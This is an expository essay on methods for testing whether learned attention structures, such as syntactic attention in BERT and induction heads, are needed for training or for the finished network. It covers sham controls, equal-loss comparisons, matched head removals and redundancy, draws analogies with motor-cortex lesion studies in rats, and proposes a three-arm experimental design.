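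Recovery after release doesn't exclude a temporary off-target effect, because release removes that effect too. A stronger test, which we can call a rescue, restores the structure while the tool is still on. For example, the experimenter could exempt the 12 heads in one of BERT's layers from the SAS penalty but keep it on the other 132. If SAS formed in the exempt heads and the model's grammatical performance returned to normal, the disturbance in the other heads could not have caused the original drop in performance.

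The exempt heads could also attend to nearby words, so this rescue could not separate the effects of SAS from those of local attention. Clamping the heads to a parser's grammatical links would restore SAS more precisely. But if the parser had seen the hidden words, its links would reveal their grammatical roles to the model, making the words easier to predict.

Another useful comparison is to apply the penalty only after the structure has formed. Ranadive and colleagues found that penalizing class selectivity later in training did little harm, so the penalty does not damage every network it acts on. But a network early in training could still be more vulnerable to disturbance of any kind.

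### Slower learning: equal steps and equal loss

A network that learns slowly has weaker capabilities at any given step. Comparing networks at equal loss helps correct for this, as in the comparison of suppressed BERT after 300,000 steps with ordinary BERT after 100,000. But the intervention also affects the loss, so matching on loss can introduce a new bias.

Suppose a penalty makes a network worse at remembering names but doesn't affect its grammar. The network will need more training than an ordinary one to reach the same loss, so at equal loss it will have had more training on grammar and may seem better at it. If a penalty instead lowers the loss for reasons unrelated to grammar, as an entropy penalty might, the network will reach the chosen loss sooner, with less training on grammar, and may seem worse at it.

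Two networks with equal total loss can also differ in which words they predict well. If 20% of hidden words depend on grammar, and the suppressed network's loss on those words is 0.5 higher, its loss on the other 80% must be 0.125 lower for the totals to match. The two networks must therefore differ in more than grammar.

*Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) reports that models with the same pre-training loss can perform differently on later tasks, even if they have the same architecture. This was especially true when the loss was close to its minimum. Larger models did better than smaller ones with the same loss, and models trained by standard methods did better than adversarially trained ones. A difference in capability between models with equal loss is therefore not enough to show that suppressing the structure caused it.

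For BERT, the bias probably favoured the suppressed network, which had trained for three times as many steps but still did worse on grammar. Its BLiMP accuracy fell from 0.67 to 0.62 between 100,000 and 300,000 steps. That change is within the noise, but a network that was only learning slowly should have been catching up.

Experimenters should report comparisons at equal training steps and at equal loss, and plot capability against loss for the ordinary, sham and suppressed networks. The plot should include the sham network because its loss may also rise, for reasons unrelated to the structure. If the ordinary and sham curves coincide and the suppressed curve lies below them, neither slower learning nor general disturbance is likely to explain the gap.

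### Lost capacity: matched removals

Some tools remove weights or training examples, so the control has to remove the same amount. For data, the control can mask random positions, as Şahin and colleagues did. For attention heads, it removes heads that don't have the structure.

In *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) tested trained language models on random tokens that repeated in nested patterns. Switching off all the induction heads reduced the models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion weights to chance performance and severely weakened one with 3 billion. As a control, switching off the same number of random non-induction heads had little or no effect, so the loss of heads in general couldn't explain the damage.

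Random heads may come from different layers than the target heads, though, and some layers matter more than others. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) therefore pairs each target head with a control head from the same layer. It studies heads in Pythia models that help distinguish the meanings of ambiguous words. In one test, it resets a head's query and key weights to their values at the first training step. The head still passes on information, but without its learned attention pattern.

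Applying this control during training is harder, because no head has a role at the start. The experimenter could train an ordinary network, note which heads become induction heads, and restart training twice from the same initial weights. One run would zero those heads from the first step, and the other would zero the same number of other heads in the same layers. The experimenter should check both runs for new induction heads, because the remaining heads may learn the same role.

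The experimenter should also choose heads on one set of data and measure the effect of removing them on another. Otherwise, heads that look important partly by luck will make that effect look too large. *Copying Before Suppression* uses separate prompts to choose the heads, calculate replacement values for their outputs and measure the final effect. It also fixes the choice of heads before measuring any effect it reports. Likewise, the experimenter can choose the strength of a penalty or the time of its release with one set of seeds and test that choice with another.

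### Dependence on the tool

A penalty acts only through the training loss, so it has no direct effect at test time. Clamps, gates and zeroed heads change the network's computation, so the experimenter must decide whether to leave them on during testing. A clamp left on might keep supplying part of the answer, as Singh and colleagues' match clamp would, but turning it off could break a network that has learned to rely on it.

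A network trained with one head zeroed might score 0.70 with the head still off and 0.55 with it on. The head never trained, so turning it on adds random signals that later layers have not learned to handle. The drop of 0.15 would be poor evidence about the structure the head might have formed. Reporting both scores reveals the problem. Ferrao and colleagues largely avoided it by training their network with and without the gates at every step.

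### Specificity: testing unrelated abilities

If losing SAS mainly harms grammar, abilities that depend less on grammar should survive. Chen and colleagues' results seem to fit this, since the suppressed network almost caught up with the ordinary one on GLUE but not on BLiMP.

But the GLUE scores came after three epochs of extra training on each task, which could have repaired some of the damage, while the BLiMP test involved no extra training. A fairer comparison would test other abilities in the same way as BLiMP, for example by checking whether the network gives a higher probability to "Paris is in France" than to "Paris is in Spain".

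Some tests are also more sensitive than others to general damage. The experimenter can measure this by stopping an ordinary network's training early and seeing how far each score falls. If early stopping lowers grammar scores much more than factual ones, a similar pattern after suppression is weak evidence of a specific effect.

BLiMP can serve as a small panel because it covers word forms and meaning as well as sentence structure. Releasing the SAS penalty at around step 6,000 lowered performance in nearly every category, which looks more like general disturbance than the loss of grammatical attention.

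In ordinary BERT, accuracy on some BLiMP tasks fell when SAS formed. If SAS caused those falls, suppressing it should prevent them. This prediction would be particularly useful to test because general damage is unlikely to improve accuracy on just those tasks.

Testing many abilities also produces more false positives. If suppression had no effect, we would still expect three or four of BLiMP's 67 tests to show a significant difference at the 5% level. Aoyama and Wilcox had this problem when they tested whether removing heads that were more specialised had a larger effect on the fit to human readers. They calculated 200 correlations across models, checkpoints, reading collections and measures of specialisation. Some were significant, but none remained so after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. An experimenter can avoid such a severe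 correction by naming one main outcome in advance and treating the rest as exploratory.

### A checklist for published studies

Leavitt and Morcos' study of class-selective neurons is a good model. Besides using 20 seeds per setting and both signs of the penalty, they corrected for multiple comparisons and confirmed the suppression with a second selectivity measure that training could not optimise directly. Few studies will have every control, but a reader can ask:

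1. Did the structure weaken on a measure other than the one that the tool targets?
2. Did a sham of the same size do clearly less harm?
3. Are there enough seeds to detect the difference between the suppressed and sham networks, and do the error bars describe seeds?
4. Did reversing the intervention have a different effect on the capability?
5. Did the capability return when the structure did, preferably with the tool still on?
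6. Does the gap appear at equal steps and at equal loss?
7. Did the control networks lose as many weights or training examples?
8. Are there results with the tool on and off, if it acts during testing?
9. Did unrelated abilities survive when tested in the same way?

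## Necessary for training or necessary in the final network

A study that passes all nine checks shows that a network learns a capability badly without the structure, but not whether the finished network uses the structure. Testing that requires removing the structure from the trained network, and the two experiments can give different results.

### Four pairs of results

| Blocking the structure during training | Removing it from the finished network | What the pair suggests | What could fake it |
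|---|---|---|---|
| Harms the capability | Harms the capability | The network needs the structure both to learn and to perform | Off-target damage from the training tool, together with brittleness |
| Harms the capability | Does no harm | The structure helped the network learn and then became dispensable | Off-target damage, or redundancy that hides a real dependence |
| Does no harm | Harms the capability | The finished network uses the structure but could have learned to do without it | Incomplete suppression, a disguised version of the structure, or brittleness |
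| Does no harm | Does no harm | The structure is a by-product or an optional extra | Incomplete suppression, together with redundancy |

Redundancy makes removal look harmless, and brittleness to unfamiliar activations makes it look harmful.

Incomplete suppression makes blocking a structure look harmless, because enough of it survives to do its job. Neuroscientists face the same problem when they silence part of a brain. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* notes that a spared portion of the target area can support some of the behaviour, while silencing tissue outside it can exaggerate the area's importance.

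A substitute mechanism is harder to classify. If a blocked network learns the capability by a different method, then learning did not require the structure, and the only mistake would be to conclude that ordinary networks don't use it. But if the substitute is the same structure in a form that the measure doesn't detect, the suppression has failed, as when Şahin and colleagues' penalised network copied through a neighbouring position.

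### Eight heads where one would do

All eight second-layer heads in Singh and colleagues' matching network behaved at least slightly like induction heads. The strongest, Head 3, scored about 98% alone, and the other seven together did about as well. Switching heads on one at a time, from strongest to weakest, lowered the loss with each addition, even when Head 3 was left out.

So the finished network didn't need any particular head. The extra heads might still have been essential during training, so Singh and colleagues retrained the network from the same starting weights with only one second-layer head active, repeating this for each of the eight heads. Every version reached the same near-perfect accuracy on the training data as the full network, but took longer.

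The extra heads were needed to learn the task quickly, but not to find the solution. An experimenter who stopped training just after the full network solved the task would have wrongly concluded that the solution required them, because the slower single-head networks would still have been guessing between two labels.

Extra heads could speed up learning without doing anything special. With *c* clamped at 1, the toy model from the clamping experiments has two numbers left to learn. If *n* heads each have their own pair and their contributions add up, the loss is

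loss = ½(1 − Σ a_i b_i)²

When every number starts at 0.1, the sum reaches 0.5 in 2.3 time units with one head, 1.9 with two, and 1.2 with eight, because more heads give the sum a larger starting value. Adding a second head therefore saves about a third of the time that using all eight saves. In the real network a second head helped much more, since pairing Head 3 with any one of the others brought the learning curve close to the full network's.

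Singh and colleagues found mixed evidence that the heads also correct one another's mistakes. Head 3 made relatively more copying errors on two of the five labels, and Heads 1 and 5 made almost none on those two. But Head 3 alone got 1,553 of the 78,400 training sequences wrong, and the other heads also did worse than usual on these, which suggests that these sequences are simply harder.

A head's importance in the full network is also a poor predictor of how well it learns alone. Head 1 was the second to emerge and the second strongest in ordinary training, but the third slowest to learn when trained alone. Training with one head tests what that head can do in a changed network, which may differ from what it does in an ordinary one.

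Every one of these networks still had a head that could perform induction, so the experiment can't show whether they could have solved the task without any such head. Anyone claiming necessity has to specify whether they mean one particular head or any head that does the job. The same distinction applies to the three previous-token heads in the first layer. When Singh and colleagues removed these heads one at a time, only one removal had a strong effect. When they removed all three but kept the second layer's value vectors intact, accuracy fell to 70%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two labels.

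The amount of redundancy also depends on how the network is trained. Kerce (2026), in *Engineering Verifiable Modularity in Transformers via Per-Layer Supervision*, compared two networks with the same architecture and training data. The first was trained only on its final layer's predictions, and the second on predictions from every layer. Switching off a pair of attention heads lowered the probability of a correctly capitalised word by 2.1 percentage points in the first network and 11.4 in the second.

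This fits the idea that training at every layer leaves fewer spares, but the capitalisation test had only eight cases. Kerce also reports a 23-fold difference on 50 pronoun problems, which means little. In that test, removing the heads raised the probability of the right answer by 1.15 points in one network and 0.05 in the other. The standard deviation was 6.32 points, so the larger effect is only about 1.3 standard errors from zero.

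### Removing specialised heads or preventing them

Aoyama and Wilcox tested both kinds of necessity on the same outcome, a model's fit to human reading times. The surprisal of a word is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, and people tend to read surprising words more slowly. To measure the fit, Aoyama and Wilcox tried to predict reading times in two ways. One regression used only the length and frequency of the current word and the few before it, and the other also used their surprisals:

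fit = log-likelihood with surprisals − log-likelihood without them

Aoyama and Wilcox used reading times from four collections: Dundee, Provo and MECO, which record eye movements, and Natural Stories, which uses self-paced reading. They considered two explanations for the late decline in fit to these reading times. Under the substructure hypothesis, the decline comes from the specialised heads' own attention patterns. Under the dynamics hypothesis, it comes from what the model learns after those heads form.

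To test the substructure hypothesis, they used GPT-2 models with one and two layers and Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, at five checkpoints each. They switched off one head at a time, recorded the change in fit, and correlated that change with how syntactic the head was and, separately, with its prefix-matching score. This gave 200 correlations.

The apparent support from one model checkpoint did not hold up across the others. In the smallest Pythia model, after 2 billion training tokens, removing heads with higher prefix-matching scores improved the fit to Dundee more, with a correlation of 0.70 across 48 heads. But more than half of the model checkpoints had no significant correlation. In the GPT-2 models, removing syntactic heads tended to improve the fit and removing induction heads tended to harm it, while the reverse was generally true in the Pythia models.

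Aoyama and Wilcox report that nothing survived the Bonferroni correction, which is hard to reconcile with this example. The corrected threshold is 0.00025, and a correlation of 0.70 across 48 heads gives a standard p-value far below that. The conflicting signs are a better reason than the correction to doubt the substructure hypothesis.

Still, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. It removed heads singly, and in Singh and colleagues' network this concealed nearly all of their importance. Aoyama and Wilcox also held the other heads' attention weights at the values they had before the removal. In Singh and colleagues' network, removing all three previous-token heads in this way left accuracy at 99.85%, because the induction heads kept the attention patterns that the missing heads had helped to produce. (Aoyama and Wilcox did get similar results when they let attention change.)

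The ablations also came early in training, because the GPT-2 checkpoints stopped at 256 million tokens while the training runs continued to 10 billion. The results are therefore better evidence about the heads just after they formed than about their role in a finished network.

### Two penalties on attention

To test the dynamics hypothesis, Aoyama and Wilcox trained GPT-2 models with either a version of Chen and colleagues' penalty on grammatical attention or a penalty on copying, each at two strengths. With the copying penalty, the loss was

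L(x) = L_CLM(x) + λ × Σ_i Σ_{j in PM(i)} α(i, j)

L_CLM is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, and PM(i) is the set of positions an induction head would attend to from position *i*. The penalty was applied to random sequences of 50 to 512 tokens, each repeated to fill the model's 1,024-token window. If the sequence has 50 tokens, an induction head at position 120 should attend to positions 71 and 21, each of which follows an earlier copy of the current token. Alternating between ordinary training and the penalty made learning very unstable, so the penalty was added at every step.

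The lower limit of 50 tokens was meant to spare behaviour other than copying, but it also exempted repetition over shorter distances. In "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", for example, the second *cat* comes seven tokens after the first. The check with repeated sequences of 50 tokens didn't test for repetition this close, so the penalised models may have continued to copy over short distances.

Penalizing grammatical attention generally improved the final fit to human readers, while penalizing copying gave mixed results. Aoyama and Wilcox call the improvement from the grammatical penalty robust across collections, but they name MECO as an exception when discussing limitations. They point to known errors in that collection, including misaligned and repeated words.

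Their models with fewer layers help explain the difference between the penalties. A GPT-2 model with no attention layers never went into decline, but a one-layer model did. Since a one-layer model can't form ordinary induction heads, those heads can't be necessary for the decline. Syntactic attention needs only one layer, so it could still be necessary. The model without attention is weaker evidence because it can't use any earlier word, so it differs from the others in far more than its lack of specialised heads.

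Another possible explanation for the improvement under the syntactic penalty is that the penalty merely slowed learning. The fit rises early in training and falls later, so slower learning would delay both the rise and the fall. The slowed model would then fit worse than the ordinary one around the ordinary model's peak and better afterwards, as happened on Dundee. Comparing the models at equal prediction loss would help to separate the two explanations.

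Aoyama and Wilcox caution that suppression may have been incomplete, and that memorisation is one part of the wider transition that could have gone ahead. This is plausible, since Chen and colleagues saw a burst of rapid information storage in BERT between the structure and capabilities onsets. The GPT-2 models also had plenty of opportunity to memorise, because they trained for 10 billion tokens on a 1-billion-token sample, which is about ten passes.

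These results only modestly favour the dynamics hypothesis over the substructure hypothesis. A weak removal experiment showed no consistent effect, and a suppression experiment showed a partial effect that slower learning might explain.

### Useless but costly to remove

A positive result from a removal experiment can also mislead. Chen and colleagues suggest that a vestigial structure can become part of a subnetwork that generates information and then cancels it, so the network can't easily recover when the structure is removed.

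Suppose an early attention head adds 3 to one coordinate of a vector. This once helped with a task, but another part of the network now does that task better, and a later layer has learned to subtract 3 to restore the original value. The head no longer contributes to the result. But if an experimenter removes it, the later layer still subtracts 3, and accuracy may fall sharply because the layers after it receive a value that never occurred in training.

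Training puts little pressure on the network to remove this arrangement, because the addition and subtraction cancel and don't increase the loss, though weight decay would slowly shrink both. If the head always added 3, replacing its output with its average instead of zero would solve the problem. But if it added anything from 1 to 5 depending on the input, and the later layer subtracted the same amount, using the average would still leave errors of up to 2.

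Chen and colleagues also borrow the idea of a spandrel from evolutionary biology. A spandrel is a trait that arose as a side effect but appears to serve a purpose, and the human chin may be one. Syntactic heads might be spandrels too, and someone who only observed them in a trained network could mistake them for working parts. Earlier pruning experiments found that removing these specialised heads did more damage than removing others, but a vestigial structure could also produce that result.

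This argument shows that damage after removing a head doesn't prove the network was using it. It doesn't show that vestigial heads are common, and Chen and colleagues don't identify one in BERT. Singh and colleagues' network fits part of the pattern. Early in training, its first-layer heads lowered the loss by writing directly to the output. By the end, cutting that direct connection reduced accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. The connection had lost its use, but removing it didn't break the network. We also don't know whether the network ever needed the connection in order to learn, because testing that would require blocking it from the start of training.

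### Learning a skill without motor cortex

A brain area can be necessary for learning a skill but unnecessary for performing it. In *Motor Cortex Is Required for Learning but Not for Executing*, Kawai, Markman and colleagues (2015) trained rats to press a lever twice, about 0.7 seconds apart. Each rat developed its own precise sequence of movements to fill the time. When the researchers destroyed the motor cortex after training, the rats produced the same movements on their first day back at the task. Rats that lost their motor cortex before training couldn't learn such a sequence. In slides from a later talk, Olveczky (2015) compares 15 intact rats with 11 that had these early lesions.

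The two lesion groups act as controls for each other. Rats with late lesions could still press the lever and time their movements, so a general loss of movement can't explain why the early group failed. But losing the motor cortex might have impaired the early group's learning in general, not just its ability to learn movement sequences.

Wolff, Ko and Ölveczky (2022), in *Distinct roles for motor cortical and thalamic inputs to striatum*, later narrowed down the pathway by silencing two inputs to the striatum, a deeper brain area involved in movement. Silencing the input from the motor cortex prevented learning but had no effect on a skill the rats had already learned. Silencing the input from the thalamus disrupted the learned skill, which shows that their method could detect a dependence when there was one.

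The finding doesn't extend to every skill. *Cortex commands the performance of skilled movement* reports that animals needed the cortex both to begin and to carry out a reach for a food pellet. Unlike the lever task, reaching requires an animal to locate a target precisely. In *The role of motor cortex in motor sequence execution*, Mizes, Lindsey and colleagues (2024) compared rats that had practised a single sequence extensively with rats that followed changing cues, and concluded that the cortex's role depends on how much flexibility the task requires. Claims about neural networks are limited in the same way, because a head that is dispensable for one capability may be essential for another.

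The method of removal may matter as well. The reaching experiment switched the cortex off suddenly with light, while Kawai and colleagues removed it permanently. *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015), by the same group and others, examined this difference in rats and songbirds. Sudden silencing could disrupt a behaviour that survived permanent removal of the same area. In The Scientist's article *Complications of Brain Manipulations*, the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi said that an acute manipulation can produce "effects at a distance". Other areas have adapted to receiving a certain input, and they may malfunction when it stops abruptly. A researcher who saw only the sudden disruption would wrongly conclude that the silenced area controlled the behaviour.

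Test-time ablation is always sudden in this sense, because the weights can't adjust to the removal. Kawai and colleagues' rats had time to adjust between surgery and their next session. But recovery time can also hide dependence. *Methods matter* describes two brain areas that can each trigger eye movements. Animals recover from the permanent loss of either one, and have lasting deficits only when they lose both.

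### A design with three arms

An experimenter can tell many of these cases apart by adding a third experiment between blocking and final removal. All three use networks with the same seeds:

1. Block the structure from the start of training to the end.
2. Let the structure and the capability form, then remove the structure and continue training without it.
3. Train normally, remove the structure at the end, and test the network with no further training.

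Suppose an ordinary network scores 0.90 and guessing scores 0.50. These invented scores show how to read the main patterns:

| Block throughout | Remove midway, keep training | Remove at the end | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.88 | The network needed the structure to learn the capability, but not to keep it |
| 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.55 | The network needed it to learn and either still uses it or is brittle without it, but can adapt |
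| 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.55 | The network needs it for both and can't replace it |
| 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.55 | The network normally uses it or is brittle without it, but can learn another way |
| 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.55 | The network can learn another way only if it starts early |
| 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.88 | The network doesn't need it, or spare copies remain |

In the second and fourth rows, the speed of recovery in the middle arm helps identify brittleness. A network should recover within a few updates if it only has to stop subtracting a value that is no longer there, but it should take longer, perhaps with a new plateau, if it has to learn a replacement. Quick recovery isn't conclusive evidence of brittleness, because a partly formed backup might also take over quickly.

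The experimenter can sharpen this test by first continuing training on data that doesn't exercise the capability. For a capability such as the copying done by induction heads, this could be text with very little repetition. If copying returns anyway, the network has probably adjusted to the missing component without relearning the skill. This is closer to what happened in Kawai and colleagues' rats, which performed the task on the first day without fresh practice.

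The middle removal should come after the structure and the capability have levelled off, but while the learning rate is still high enough for the network to build a replacement. The experimenter also has to keep suppressing and measuring the structure after removing it, because further training may rebuild it in other heads.

Ideally, all three arms use the same tool. A loss penalty can act in the first two but has no effect at test time, so the third would need a different tool, and that change might cause a disagreement between arms. Zeroing a group of heads or clamping their attention works in all three. In the final test, the experimenter should remove all the heads that have the structure at once, then repeat the test with average outputs instead of zeros. Each arm also needs a matched control that removes other heads at the same point.

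Existing studies cover parts of this design. Singh and colleagues include the first and last arms, but their first arm blocks seven of eight heads rather than induction itself. Ranadive and colleagues come closest to including the middle arm in their experiments on class-selective neurons, where suppression throughout training did severe damage and suppression from a later epoch did very little.

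The middle arm would be especially useful for the reading-time puzzle. Aoyama and Wilcox could let the syntactic heads form, then switch on the penalty after 64 million tokens and continue training to 10 billion. If the fit to reading times stopped declining, the heads' continued presence would be a more likely cause of the decline than their arrival. If the fit declined as usual even though the heads had gone, their arrival might already have set the later course of learning, or the heads might have had nothing to do with the decline. Comparing this run with one penalized from the start would help to decide between those two explanations.
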